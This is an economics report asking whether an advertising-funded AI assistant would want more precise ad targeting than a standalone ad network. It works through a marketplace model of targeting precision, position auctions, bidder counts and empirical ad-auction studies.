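# Would an advertising-funded AI assistant invest more in targeting its users than a standalone ad network?

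## The two businesses being compared

Targeted advertising means choosing which ad a person sees based on what the seller of the ad space knows or guesses about that person. Some firms that do this earn money only from advertising, while others also run a shop. Amazon, for instance, takes a share of the price when outside sellers make sales on its site, and it also sells those sellers prominent places in its search results. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have recently begun to carry ads too, and many people ask them what to buy.

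For a firm that sells ads, knowing the customer better can raise one kind of income and lower another, so a firm with both kinds has to weigh the gain against the loss. Zhang, Kwark and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Advertising and Marketplace Functions of E-commerce Platforms*, conclude from an economic model that a company running both a marketplace and its advertising wants targeting at least as precise as an advertising firm with no marketplace would choose. They were responding to regulators who want to split the two functions, and were writing about online shops, not chatbots. Whether their reasoning also applies to an AI assistant depends first on who pays whom.

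### One shopper, three firms

Suppose someone wants running shoes and is reading a running magazine's website. A standalone ad network fills the space beside the article. It earns money only from selling ads and takes no share of the sales that follow. Shoe sellers pay the network, and the network pays the magazine. The shopper gives attention in exchange for the article, which Davide Proserpio and Kenneth Wilbur (2025), writing on the blog *Platform Papers*, liken to barter. If the shopper then buys a $120 pair, the network earns nothing more. The price of the shoes affects the network's revenue only to the extent that a seller with a better margin will bid more for the ad.

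On Amazon, the same shopper types "running shoes" into the search box. Amazon's *Standard selling fees* lists a 15% commission on footwear, with advertising as a separate, optional cost. Amazon therefore keeps $18 of the $120, whether or not an ad led to the sale. The commission rate, r, is this share of the price, here 0.15. If the seller has also bought a sponsored placement (a position in a list, page or conversation that a seller pays for), Amazon collects an advertising fee too. A firm that earns both commissions and advertising fees is an integrated platform. Proserpio and Wilbur argue that successful marketplaces tend to become integrated platforms because, as listings pile up, shoppers struggle to find products, prominence becomes scarce, and the platform starts to sell it. Amazon took in $56 billion from advertising in 2024.

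A shopper might instead ask a chat assistant, which suggests some shoes and shows a paid placement near its answer. A shoe seller pays the assistant's owner for the placement, and the owner may also take a commission if the shopper buys inside the chat. OpenAI took steps toward both kinds of income in early 2026. It began testing ads in February, and *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported a fee on purchases completed in ChatGPT from merchants using Shopify's shop software, which would be $4.80 on a $120 pair. By March, OpenAI had pulled back from checkout to concentrate on helping people find products, according to *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (Axios, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced a way for its AI agents to pay for things on a user's behalf in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *What ChatGPT Wallet means for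 OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI takes no cut of those purchases to start. For now, ChatGPT therefore looks more like the ad network than like Amazon.

### How the auction sets the price

An ad at the top of a page gets more clicks than one lower down. A position auction assigns the places by bid, so the highest bidder gets the best place, the next highest gets the second best, and so on. Advertisers in search auctions usually pay per click.

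GoTo, which introduced the format in 1997, charged each advertiser its own bid. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) explains why this was unstable. No advertiser wanted to pay more than a cent above the next bid, so advertisers kept revising their bids, and some built robots to do it faster. In 2002 Google began charging each advertiser only the amount needed to keep its place, which in the simplest case is the bid of the advertiser just below. With a single place for sale, this is an ordinary second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

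An invented example with two shoe sellers and two ad places shows how the rule affects the ad seller's income. One seller offers a trail shoe and the other a road shoe, both at $120 on a marketplace that charges a 15% commission. After the $18 commission and $62 of costs, each seller keeps $40 a pair. Of every thousand shoppers, 100 click on the ad in the top place and 70 on the ad below it, a drop-off that *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* (Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz, 2024) calls fairly typical. Suppose everyone knows that these shoppers run on trails. One in ten of those who click on the trail shoe buys it, so a click is worth $4 to its seller. One in twenty of those who click on the road shoe buys it, so a click is worth $2 to its seller.

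The losing bidder gets the lower place for free, so each seller bids only for the 30 extra clicks that the top place brings. The winner pays a fee on all 100 clicks in the top place, so each seller bids the value of the extra clicks divided by 100. The extra clicks are worth 30 × $4 = $120 to the trail seller, who bids $1.20 a click, and $60 to the road seller, who bids $0.60. The trail seller wins and pays $0.60 a click, and the ad seller earns $60 per thousand shoppers.

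If the trail shoe became so popular that a click on it was worth $8, its seller would bid $2.40, and the ad seller would still earn $60. If a click on the road shoe were worth only $1, the ad seller's income would drop to $30. The higher bidder gets the top place but pays a price set by the lower bid, so the ad seller does best when the two shoe sellers want the same shopper about equally.

Real auctions usually adjust the bids before ranking the ads. Google multiplies each bid by a quality score, which at first was simply the click-through rate, the probability that a person shown the ad clicks on it. It ranks the ads by the product and charges the winner the least it could have bid while keeping its place. *Algorithmic Methods for Sponsored Search Advertising* (2008) gives the price per click as the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's click-through rate, divided by the winner's click-through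 rate. Income per ad shown is that price times the winner's click-through rate, so the winner's rate cancels, leaving the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's click-through rate. The ad therefore still sells for little when the runner-up is weak.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests that advertisers paying per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. ChatGPT has generally shown one advertiser at a time, but MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports a test of ad units that show several, which would bring ChatGPT's auction close to the position auction described here.

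Not every ad seller uses the second-price rule. Google's AdSense, which fills ad space on other companies' websites and so resembles the network in the running-magazine case, has moved to a first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids. A bidder there still has reason to bid less when it expects a weak rival, but the link between the rival's strength and the price is looser. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz find that, in a two-bidder model where click probabilities vary at random, the first-price rule brings in over 60% more income than the second-price rule when the lower place gets 70% as many clicks as the top one. Zhang and colleagues give both of their firms a second-price auction, so auction format doesn't affect the comparison, but their ad firm is somewhat unlike AdSense.

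### What targeting precision means

Zhang and colleagues picture shoppers standing evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with one seller's product at each end. A shopper's place on the line represents taste: someone at 0.1 much prefers the product at 0, and someone at 0.5 likes both equally. The platform receives a signal about where a given shopper stands. With probability β the signal reveals the true place, and otherwise it is uninformative. This β is the targeting precision. At 0 the firm knows nothing about the individual, and at 1 it knows the person's taste exactly. (With only two kinds of shopper, equally common, an uninformative signal would name the right kind half the time by luck. A β of 0.6 would then mean a correct guess in 80% of cases.)

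Precision, β, measures how good a firm's guess about a user is, not how much data the firm holds. More data can improve the guess, but a network might have ten years of someone's browsing history and still not know whether they run on trails, while an assistant might learn it from one remark about muddy paths.

Disclosure, also a separate matter, is how much of the platform's knowledge reaches the advertisers or their bids before the auction. In the model, disclosure is in effect complete, because each seller sets bids in advance for every possible signal and the platform applies them when the shopper arrives. In ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, while advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A firm can thus target ads very precisely and tell bidders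 very little. This matters to the argument because a seller who does not know that a shopper prefers the rival's shoe has no reason to lower the bid.

Persuasive power is the ability to change what someone buys, as opposed to predicting what they would like. In the model, the shopper's taste is fixed, and the platform can only affect which product the shopper is more likely to click on. An assistant can also argue for a product, and may do so better if it knows the person well. It could use that ability for steering, which means moving a person towards a product because someone pays for it, whether or not it suits the person best. But steering doesn't require knowing the person, since a salesman can steer a stranger, and it is possible to predict someone's taste accurately without trying to change it.

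### The question and the argument

The two firms being compared have the same data about the same shoppers, are equally good at drawing conclusions from it, and have the same costs. One earns only from ads, while the other also receives a commission on sales. The question is which firm would choose the higher β.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the standalone ad firm is what regulators would get by spinning off the marketplace's advertising arm, not a rival with its own customers. Shoppers, sellers and auction rules stay the same, and sellers still pay the marketplace its commission. The only difference is whether the firm that chooses the targeting precision, β, also receives that commission. Improving precision costs almost nothing in the model, so a firm rejects more precision only because it would reduce the firm's income. "Invest more" here means wanting more precision at the same cost.

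An assistant may well have more information about its users than an ad network does, since people tell chatbots a great deal and an assistant can build a detailed user model (what it has inferred about a person from conversations and other data). But this affects its ability to target ads, which is separate from its incentive to invest in targeting. A firm might know a lot about its users and prefer to keep much of that knowledge out of its ad auctions, while another might want precise targeting but lack the data for it.

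The argument that an assistant would want more precision has four premises:

1. More precise targeting lowers advertising revenue.
2. More precise targeting raises income from sales.
3. An integrated platform earns enough from sales for the gain there to outweigh the loss on ads.
4. An AI assistant that recommends products and sells sponsored placements resembles such a platform.

Zhang and colleagues argue for the claims about marketplaces, though the third holds only when the commission rate is high enough. They do not extend these claims to AI assistants.

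Suppose half of the shoe sellers' shoppers run on trails and half on roads, and at first nobody can tell which is which. A click is then worth $3 on average to either seller. Both bid $0.90, and the ads bring in $90 per thousand shoppers. With perfect precision, and bids that depend on the signal, one seller is always at a disadvantage, and the ads bring in only $60. At an intermediate precision β, the income is $90 − $30β. An ad network facing these two sellers would therefore not want precision even if it were free.

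The marketplace also earns commission on sales. If each click is a separate chance of a sale, a thousand shoppers buy 12.75 pairs when the firm knows nothing about them and 13.5 pairs when the right shoe is always on top. At $18 a pair, that adds $13.50 in commission, less than the $30 lost on ads, so better matching alone loses money here. But the sellers may also raise their prices, since each now competes less for the shoppers who already prefer its shoe. If they sold as many pairs as before, the marketplace would break even when both charged $125 and gain when they charged more, counting the higher ad bids that a larger margin allows. Higher prices also drive the gain in commission in the model of Zhang and colleagues.

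A lower commission rate makes precision harder to justify. At a 4% commission and the original $120 price, the extra sales would bring in only $3.60. The loss on ads would grow to about $40, because sellers who keep more of each sale bid more for the top place, which puts more ad revenue at risk.

Each premise needs separate testing because each could fail for a different reason. The fall in ad revenue might disappear if there were ten shoe sellers instead of two, or if the bidders never learned what the platform knows. The rise in sales income depends heavily on sellers raising prices when targeting improves, and real sellers may not do so. The shoe example suggests that whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the commission rate. The comparison with an assistant currently looks weakest. An assistant that takes no cut of sales has a commission rate of zero, so on this argument it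 would have no more incentive to target precisely than the ad network does, unless it benefits from knowing its users in some other way.

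## The model in which integration favours precision

The claims about ad revenue, sales income and the balance between them all come from Zhang and colleagues' small model, which places shoppers on a line between two sellers. The mathematics is fairly simple, and working through it shows which parts of the conclusion hold generally and which depend on the numbers chosen.

### How shoppers choose

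The trail shoe is at 0 and the road shoe is at 1. A shopper would pay up to v for a shoe that suited them perfectly. The misfit cost, t, is the difference in value between a perfect match and the worst possible one. Someone at 0.2 therefore values the trail shoe at v − 0.2t and the road shoe at v − 0.8t. If v is 1 and t is 0.6, those values are 0.88 and 0.52. With both shoes priced at 0.534, this shopper would buy the trail shoe, but would rather buy nothing than buy the road shoe.

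Both sellers end up charging the same price, p, so the farthest a shopper can stand from either shoe and still think it worth the price is z = (v − p)/t. Zhang and colleagues require v to be less than 2t and above a floor that depends on the click rates, which keeps z between a half and 1. Shoppers near the middle of the line would then accept either shoe, and shoppers near an end would accept only the closer one.

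Shoppers in the model learn about a shoe only by clicking on its ad, since the page has no ordinary search results. A shopper clicks the top ad with probability α and the lower ad with a smaller probability δ, and the two clicks are independent. With α = 0.7 and δ = 0.65, 24.5% of shoppers click only the top ad, 19.5% click only the lower one, 45.5% click both and 10.5% click neither. Someone who clicks one ad buys that shoe or nothing. Someone who clicks both compares the shoes and takes the better deal, so the order of the ads matters only for shoppers who click just one.

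First, a regulator decides whether the marketplace may run its own advertising. The firm that runs the advertising then chooses the targeting precision, β. The sellers observe β and set their prices and bids at the same time. Finally, the shoppers arrive, the firm gets a signal about each of them, the auction places the ads, and the shoppers click and buy. Each seller charges all shoppers the same price, and only the bids depend on the signal. The commission rate, r, stays the same throughout.

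### Why the disadvantaged seller bids less

A shopper clicks only the trail ad with probability α(1 − δ) if it is on top, and with probability (1 − α)δ if it is below. The top place therefore raises the seller's chance of having the shopper to itself by α − δ. The value of this to the seller depends on whether the shopper would then buy, and on the p(1 − r) that the seller keeps from a sale.

Suppose the signal puts the shopper within distance z of the trail shoe. With probability β the signal is right, and the shopper will buy the shoe after looking at it. With probability 1 − β the signal is uninformative, and the seller faces an average shopper, who buys with probability z. The trail seller therefore bids

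(α − δ)(1 − r)p[β + (1 − β)z].

If the signal puts the shopper farther away than z, a correct signal means no sale. Only the chance of a wrong signal gives the top place any value, and the bid is

(α − δ)(1 − r)p(1 − β)z.

The two bids are equal when there is no precision, because the sellers have no information that would make them bid differently. The gap between the bids widens as β rises. At β = 1, a seller bids nothing for a shopper who is out of reach, and the rival gets the top place for free because the winner pays the loser's bid.

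The earlier shoe arithmetic had only two kinds of shopper. On a line there are also people in the middle who would accept either shoe, and better information makes them more expensive to reach: both sellers learn that the shopper is a likely buyer, and both bid high. When the bids tie, the nearer shoe gets the top place. Precision therefore raises the price of advertising to undecided shoppers and lowers it for shoppers with clear tastes. Averaged over everyone, ad revenue per shopper is

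α(α − δ)(1 − r)p[z − β(1 − z)].

At a given product price this falls as β rises, so the loss on clear-cut shoppers outweighs the gain on undecided ones.

### Why prices rise

A seller considering a higher price weighs the extra money from each sale against the sales it would lose. Precision reduces those losses. With β = 0, the people who look only at the trail ad come from all along the line, and a slightly higher price would stop some of them from buying. With β = 1, everyone who looks only at the trail ad in the top place comes from the trail half of the line. They would all pay more than the going price, so a small increase loses none of them.

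In the lower place the opposite happens. The trail seller now meets only people from the road half, and more of them are wavering. But fewer people look only at the lower ad, so on balance each seller's customers become less sensitive to price. The size of the effect depends on α − δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the price rise is larger when the top ad gets more clicks and smaller when the lower ad does. The price that both sellers choose is

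p = [αδt + v(α + δ − 2αδ) − β(α − δ)(v − t)] / [2(α + δ) − 3αδ − 2β(α − δ)].

Total sales value, meaning price times the number of pairs sold, also has a short formula. At the best price, the number of pairs a seller sells equals the price times the number of sales it would lose per unit of price increase. Adding the two sellers together gives a sales value per shopper of

p²[α(1 − β) + δ(1 − α + β)]/t.

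The term in square brackets measures how sensitive shoppers are to price, and it falls as β rises.

Zhang and colleagues argue that prices also rise because sellers compete less fiercely for shoppers who click both ads, since a shopper located by the signal is less likely to be exactly in the middle. Their equations do not contain this effect. The trail seller's expected sales to people who click both ads are αδ times the share of the line that prefers the trail shoe at the posted prices, whatever β is. β has no effect on these sales because these shoppers see both shoes anyway and both sellers have already set their prices. The whole price rise comes from people who look at only one ad.

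Zhang and colleagues' name for the mechanism, "softer price competition", is therefore slightly misleading. Each seller charges more because the people who see only its shoe are better matched to it. De Cornière and De Nijs had found the same effect in *Online Advertising and Privacy* (2015), using a model with a single ad slot, where the winning advertiser has no rival for the shopper. In their model, an advertiser sets its price before it learns anything about individual shoppers. If the platform shares its data, the advertiser knows it will win only the shoppers who suit its product best, so it prices for them. In their numerical example with five advertisers, sharing the data raises the product price from 1.11 to 1.19, about 7%. When they add a second slot and let the two advertised products compete, sharing the data can raise or lower the price, because a winner can also expect a stronger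 rival in the other slot.

### Which precision each firm chooses

The ad-only firm's problem is simple. In the model its revenue falls with every increase in β, so it chooses zero.

An integrated platform also receives a commission of r times the sales value. A higher commission rate makes precision more attractive, because the platform gets a larger share of any increase in sales and, as in the shoe example, has less ad revenue to lose. Zhang and colleagues show that there are two critical rates. At or below the lower one, the platform chooses zero precision, like the ad-only firm. At or above the higher one, it chooses full precision. Between the two, it chooses an intermediate level, at which a little more precision would reduce ad revenue by as much as it raised commission.

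The two firms behave identically below the lower critical rate, so the paper concludes only that the integrated platform wants "at least" as much precision.

To see how large these effects are, take v = 1, t = 0.6, α = 0.7 and δ = 0.65. The click rates come from one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, but the calculation below is this report's own, using their formulas. All amounts except the price are averages per visiting shopper.

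| | No precision (β = 0) | Full precision (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of either shoe | 0.534 | 0.561 |
| Pairs sold | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Sales value | 0.425 | 0.443 |
| Ad revenue | 0.0145(1 − r) | 0.0091(1 − r) |

If one unit is $100, the price rises from $53.41 to $56.11. At the old price, better-matched ads would have raised sales from 0.797 to 0.808 pairs per shopper, but the higher price more than cancels that gain, so slightly fewer people buy. About a third of the increase in sales value comes from better matching and the rest from the higher price.

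On the advertising side, full precision raises the high bid from 0.0207(1 − r) to 0.0281(1 − r). But that bid sets the price only for the 46% of shoppers in the middle. For the other 54%, the losing seller bids nothing.

Going from no precision to full precision adds about 0.018 to sales value and lowers ad revenue by about 0.0054(1 − r), where r is the fraction of sales value the platform gets. Some precision is profitable once r is above roughly 0.21, and full precision is the most profitable choice above roughly 0.25. At a commission of 23%, the platform would raise precision only to a β of about 0.47. Amazon's 15% commission on shoes is below both thresholds, so with these numbers a marketplace charging that rate would choose no more precision than the ad-only firm.

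The thresholds change considerably with the click rates. With α = 0.3, δ = 0.15 and t = 0.55, fewer people click and the top place has a bigger advantage. Some precision is then profitable above about 0.16, but full precision is profitable only above about 0.42. Full precision also raises the price much more, by 36%, from 0.503 to 0.682. This is because the top place matters more, so precision changes each seller's audience more.

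Both examples depend on sellers raising their prices. If prices stayed at their β = 0 level, the commission rate at which precision becomes profitable would rise from 0.21 to 0.41 when α is 0.7, and from 0.16 to 0.23 when α is 0.3. Better matching would still bring in some extra commission, but the platform would need a larger share of each sale to make up for the lost ad revenue.

### Two errors in the paper

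The bids in the model are too low. Zhang and colleagues set each bid equal to what a seller gains, per shopper, from having the top place, but then have the winner pay that amount per click. Since only a fraction α of shoppers click the top ad, the seller would pay only α times what it was willing to pay. In the earlier shoe example, each seller divided the value of the top place by the number of clicks, as sellers also do in the equilibrium that Edelman and colleagues describe.

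Dividing the bids by α raises ad revenue by the same proportion at every level of precision. The sellers' prices do not change, because each seller's ad payment depends on its rival's bid and not on its own price. The ad-only firm still chooses zero precision, and the integrated platform still chooses at least as much. But the platform now has more ad revenue to lose from precision, so it needs a higher commission to make precision profitable. In the first example the thresholds rise from 0.21 and 0.25 to about 0.28 and 0.32. In the example with fewer clicks, the commission rate above which some precision is profitable rises from 0.16 to about 0.39. The correction is larger there because α is 0.3 instead of 0.7, so dividing by it raises ad revenue more.

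The correction doesn't change the direction of the result but makes it less relevant in practice. In the low-click example, a platform that charges 20% would want some precision under the published version but none after the correction.

The other error is in the proof that ad revenue falls as precision rises. The proof divides by the square of the price formula's denominator, 2(α + δ) − 3αδ − 2β(α − δ). Zhang and colleagues state that this denominator grows with β, but it shrinks, because β appears only in a term that is subtracted. The numerator shrinks too, so the printed argument doesn't establish whether the whole fraction rises or falls.

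The result is nonetheless correct. The low bid is proportional to (1 − β)p(v − p). The product p(v − p) is largest when p is v/2 and shrinks as p rises above that. In the model p is always at least v/2, because Zhang and colleagues assume that v is less than 2t, and p rises with β. So as β rises, both 1 − β and p(v − p) fall, and so does the low bid. Total ad revenue, which is proportional to (1 + β)p(v − p)/t − βp, also falls as β rises. It would fall even at a fixed price, and the increase in p reduces it further.

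### Who gains if a regulator separates the two businesses

In the model, splitting the advertising from the marketplace affects sellers and shoppers only by changing the choice of precision, β. If the independent ad firm chose the same precision as the platform, prices, bids and purchases would stay the same. Both firms do choose the same precision, zero, when the commission rate is at or below the lower threshold.

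Above that threshold, separation reduces precision, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it leaves sellers no better off and consumers no worse off. In the abstract they write the reverse, that separation "benefits the sellers, hurts the consumers". This appears to be a mistake, because the introduction, main proposition and proof all give the first result.

Sellers lose from separation because less precision means lower product prices and more expensive ads. Consumers gain because they save more from the lower prices than they lose from seeing worse-matched ads. In the first example, with a commission of 30%, separation would reduce β from 1 to 0. Consumer surplus (the value shoppers get from their purchases minus what they pay) would rise by about 7%, and sellers' profits would fall by about 5%.

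Prices and ad fees only move money between parties, so society's welfare depends on whether people buy shoes and how well the shoes suit them. Less precise targeting shows more people the wrong shoe, but lower prices lead more people to buy. Zhang and colleagues prove that separation makes society worse off if r is above the lower threshold, t is greater than (3 − √6)v, and δ is greater than 4t/(3v − t).

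The second condition requires t to be at least about 0.55 times v. With t at that level, the third requires δ to be above about 0.9, so more than about nine in ten shoppers would have to click the *lower* ad. The required click rate rises with t and reaches 1 when t is 0.6 times v. The proof therefore covers only a narrow range of cases, and none in which an ordinary share of people click on ads.

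The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so society can also lose from separation when they don't hold. In the example with α = 0.7, for instance, separation lowers total value by about half a percent. With α = 0.3 and the same 30% commission, the platform would choose a β of about 0.43, and separation would raise total value by about 1.5% and consumer surplus by about 14%. Zhang and colleagues also find numerically that separation can benefit society when shoppers' tastes are weak or when few shoppers click. Their closing claim that integration has a critical role in maximizing social welfare is stronger than these results support.

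The welfare comparison also holds the commission rate fixed. A marketplace that lost its advertising income might raise its commission, and sellers could then pass some of the increase on to shoppers through higher prices.

### What the model takes for granted

The ad-only firm in the model wants no targeting, even if it is free. This is hard to reconcile with the advertising industry's heavy spending on targeting, and it suggests that the result depends strongly on at least one assumption.

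The most likely explanation is that the model assumes two bidders. When one seller learns that it can't win a shopper, the other has no rival left to push up the price of the ad. De Cornière and De Nijs find that an ad-funded platform tends to withhold its data when there are few bidders and share it when there are many.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the top place has no minimum price, or reserve price, while Edelman and colleagues note that search engines do charge one. In the first example, suppose that the ad-only firm refused to sell clicks in the top place for less than they fetch without targeting, 0.0207(1 − r). If the sellers kept the product prices that the model predicts, full precision would then bring in 0.0169(1 − r) per shopper from ads, about 16% *more* than no precision. Both the ad-only firm and the integrated platform would choose full precision.

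Click rates in the model depend only on an ad's position. A trail runner is as likely to click on the road shoe as on the trail shoe in the same position, and discovers the mismatch only on the product page. Zhang and colleagues remark that the number of clicks rises with precision, but in their equations it is α + δ per shopper at every β. If people click more on ads that suit them, better targeting would produce more paid clicks, which would partly offset the fall in the price per click. The ad-only firm might then want some precision.

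The model assumes that precision costs almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that positive costs would not change the results qualitatively, but the gains from precision can be small. With a 30% commission in the first example, full precision raises the platform's total income by a little over 1%. If a targeting system cost more than that, the integrated platform would choose zero precision, as the ad-only firm does, and the result would keep its direction but have no practical effect.

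The model also assumes full disclosure. *Designing an Online Retail Marketplace* instead assumes a marketplace that earns both commissions and ad revenue and has information about consumers that its sellers lack. If the sellers cannot use that information in their bids, the platform could still use it to place ads without losing the competition between bidders.

Finally, the platform is a monopoly, so neither shoppers nor sellers can go elsewhere when targeting pushes prices up. In the low-click example, moving from no precision to full precision would cut consumer surplus by about 44%. A platform with a competitor would have to expect some shoppers to leave, and it would lose the commissions and clicks they generate.

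## When better targeting lowers the price of an ad

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the ad-only firm probably wants no targeting because only two sellers bid for its ads. A simple auction shows how much the number of bidders matters.

### From two bidders to ten

Suppose a firm sells a single ad slot in a second-price auction. Each bidder values a click at 1 if the user is a good match for its product and at 0 if not. Each bidder has a 50% chance of a good match, independent of the other bidders. For simplicity, every ad gets exactly one click.

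If the firm hides the match, a click is worth 0.50 on average to each bidder, so they all bid 0.50 and the firm earns 0.50. If it reveals the match, bidders with a good match bid 1 and the others bid 0. The price is 1 when at least two bidders are good matches, and 0 otherwise. With two bidders, both are good matches a quarter of the time, so the firm earns 0.25 on average.

| Number of bidders | Firm's income if it hides the match | Firm's income if it reveals the match | Advertisers' combined profit if it reveals the match |
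|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With targeting, advertisers profit only when exactly one of them is a good match and gets the click for nothing. When the firm hides the match, they make no profit, because the winner pays 0.50 for a click worth 0.50 on average. Advertisers therefore gain from targeting however many there are, but the firm gains only if there are at least four.

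An imperfect signal gives results in between. If the signal has precision β, a click is worth (1 + β)/2 on average after a favourable signal and (1 − β)/2 after an unfavourable one. The firm then earns 0.50 − 0.25β with two bidders and about 0.50 + 0.31β with five, so it prefers no precision with two bidders and as much as possible with five. With three bidders it earns 0.50 at any β.

Most products suit far fewer than half of all users, and the rarer good matches are, the more bidders the firm needs before revealing them raises its income. If each bidder has a one-in-ten chance of being a good match, the firm needs six bidders. If the chance is one in a hundred, it needs 16. With a one-in-a-hundred chance and only five bidders, revealing the match would cost the firm about nine-tenths of its income, because an auction would almost never include two good matches.

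### Why markets group unlike things together

Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Online Advertising*, compare ad targeting to the wheat trade. In the early nineteenth century, buyers inspected samples of grain in each negotiation. Standard grades later allowed them to treat slightly different wheat as the same product, which Levin and Milgrom call conflation. One advantage of conflation is that it brings more bidders to each sale. A firm that treats N ad places as interchangeable needs only N + 1 serious bids to get a roughly competitive price, while a firm that sells each place separately needs 2N, with two bids for each place.

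Bidding also takes effort, which can further reduce the number of bidders in auctions that already attract few. Levin and Milgrom describe a model in which every bid has a small cost, so advertisers bid only if they expect to win. If the firm auctions each place separately, each auction attracts one bidder, who pays the minimum price.

In Levin and Milgrom's example from 2009, Facebook suggested a price of 3 to 13 cents a click for ads aimed at Harvard economics majors, while ads aimed at all Harvard graduates cost 54 to 71 cents. They infer that few advertisers were bidding for such a narrow group, though they allow that economics students may be worth less to advertisers. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which less competition among advertisers lowers the price.

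Targeting can also reduce bids when some advertisers know more than others. Levin and Milgrom repeat a story, which they say may be apocryphal, about a proposed deal under which Yahoo would have shown McDonald's ads when the sun was shining or the stock market was up, leaving the rainy days to other burger chains. Advertisers who suspect that a rival has taken the best users have reason to bid less for the rest, or not to bid. Zhang and colleagues' model omits this problem because both of its sellers can use the same signal.

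### How many bidders are enough

Hummel and McAfee, then at Google and Microsoft, worked out general conditions in *When Does Improved Targeting Increase Revenue?* (2015). They compare an auction in which bidders know only their average value for a user with one in which each bidder learns its exact value before bidding. They assume that the bidders' values are independent.

With two bidders, revealing the values always lowers the firm's income, even if one bidder is much stronger than the other. The firm receives the lower of the two values, which on average can't exceed either bidder's average. This is true even when the two values aren't independent, so it also covers the shoe sellers, whose interests in any given shopper are opposed.

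With three bidders, the firm receives the middle value, so it gains if the median value is above the mean. Hummel and McAfee think the median is more often below the mean, because in most realistic cases there are many low values and a few high ones.

With four or more bidders, the firm gains by revealing the values if all bidders draw them from the same distribution and very high values are not too common. The exact condition is that the hazard rate, f(v)/(1 − F(v)), which is the density of values at v divided by the share of values above v, never falls as v rises. The exponential distribution only just meets this condition because its hazard rate is constant. If values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the firm earns 1 by hiding them and 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n by revealing them to n bidders, which is 0.83 with three bidders, 1.08 with four and 1.93 with ten.

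Four bidders is not a safe rule for products that suit few people. Hummel and McAfee note that for any number of bidders, hiding the bidders' values is more profitable under some distribution with enough weight on rare, very high values. The one-in-a-hundred match is an example.

Counting bidders is also not enough if one of them dominates. In a version of the model with bidders of unequal strength, revealing the values raises income if the strongest bidder wins less than 30.4% of the time. Above that level, the result depends on how often the second-strongest bidder wins. If the strongest wins half of the auctions, the formula guarantees a gain only if the second-strongest wins no more than about 28%. The remaining bidders must together be strong enough to push up the price somewhat.

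A minimum price can help, but less reliably than in the two-seller model. In the example with values of 1 and 0, a firm with two bidders would earn 0.75 by revealing the match and refusing to sell for less than 1, compared with 0.50 by hiding the match. This works because the firm knows exactly what a good match is worth. Hummel and McAfee show that if values vary continuously and high ones are no more common than low ones, hiding the values from two bidders still earns more, even when the firm sets the best possible minimum price. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the firm would earn 0.42 by revealing them and 0.50 by hiding them.

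When several ad places are sold together, it takes more bidders for better targeting to raise income. With two places and bidders' values spread evenly from 0 to 1, revealing the values lowers income with three bidders and raises it with five. With four, it raises income only if the top place gets more than three times as many clicks as the lower one.

In the shoe example, suppose there are now two sellers of trail shoes and two of road shoes. If nobody knows what the shoppers want, a click is worth $3 to all four sellers, and the two places, which get 170 clicks per thousand shoppers, bring in $510. If everyone knows that the shoppers run on trails, the trail sellers take both places. But the lower place costs only $2 a click, which is what a road seller would pay, so total income falls to $400. With three sellers of each kind, a third trail seller competes for the lower place, and income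 rises to $680.

### What happened when real bidders learned more

In May 2016, a private European ad exchange began telling all of its roughly 500 approved ad buyers which site or section an ad would appear on. Before that, buyers could often identify the user through cookies but knew only the broad category of the website, such as news or finance. In *Context information increases revenue in ad auctions*, Ada, Abou Nabout and Feit (2020) compared prices on 57 sites before and after the change with prices in the same months of 2015. They estimate that the change raised income per thousand ads offered for sale by €0.154. The average site had been earning €0.88.

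On the quarter of sites with the fewest buyers, the estimated gain was only 0.4 cents. This fits the theory, but the estimates are too noisy to rule out that thin and thick sites gained equally. After the change, even the thinnest sites had more than eight different winning buyers a day, so they were not two-bidder markets, although the number bidding in each auction is unknown. Small sites that industry experts rated as premium gained the most, about 47 cents, so a small audience does not necessarily mean a thin market.

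This is good evidence that an exchange with many buyers can earn more by giving them more information. It is weaker evidence about the effect of giving them more information about users, because the new information was about the website and buyers already had data about the users.

*Essays on Market Design and Information Provision in Digital Advertising* (Dias de Sousa, 2026) examines knowledge of users directly, focusing on retargeting, the practice of showing ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's website. The data cover 1.4 billion ad auctions in Brazil, all won by clients of one advertising company. In a one-week sample, retargeting accounted for 2.3% of the auctions and 39.6% of the spending.

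Retargeting should produce thin markets, since any given person has visited few advertisers' sites. Dias de Sousa therefore built a model in which advertisers choose between retargeting and broad campaigns and decide how much to bid. In the model, banning the third-party cookies that make retargeting possible cuts auction income by 64.7%. Worse matching alone would cut it by 88.7%, but advertisers switch to broad campaigns and compete harder there, which offsets 24.1 percentage points of the loss.

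The model therefore does show a thin-market effect, but it is much smaller than the value of the match. This is because the second-highest retargeting bid, in the data used to estimate the model, averages about 60 times the second-highest bid in broad campaigns. A person who has visited one shoe shop's website may well have visited another's, and bids from two such shops are enough to push up the price.

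Dias de Sousa also varies precision, the probability that a person the system identifies as a past visitor really is one. As precision falls from 100% to about 20%, income falls too. Below that, income rises again because broad campaigns replace targeted ones. A firm in this market would therefore want high precision, but if it started with very low precision, its first improvements might reduce its income.

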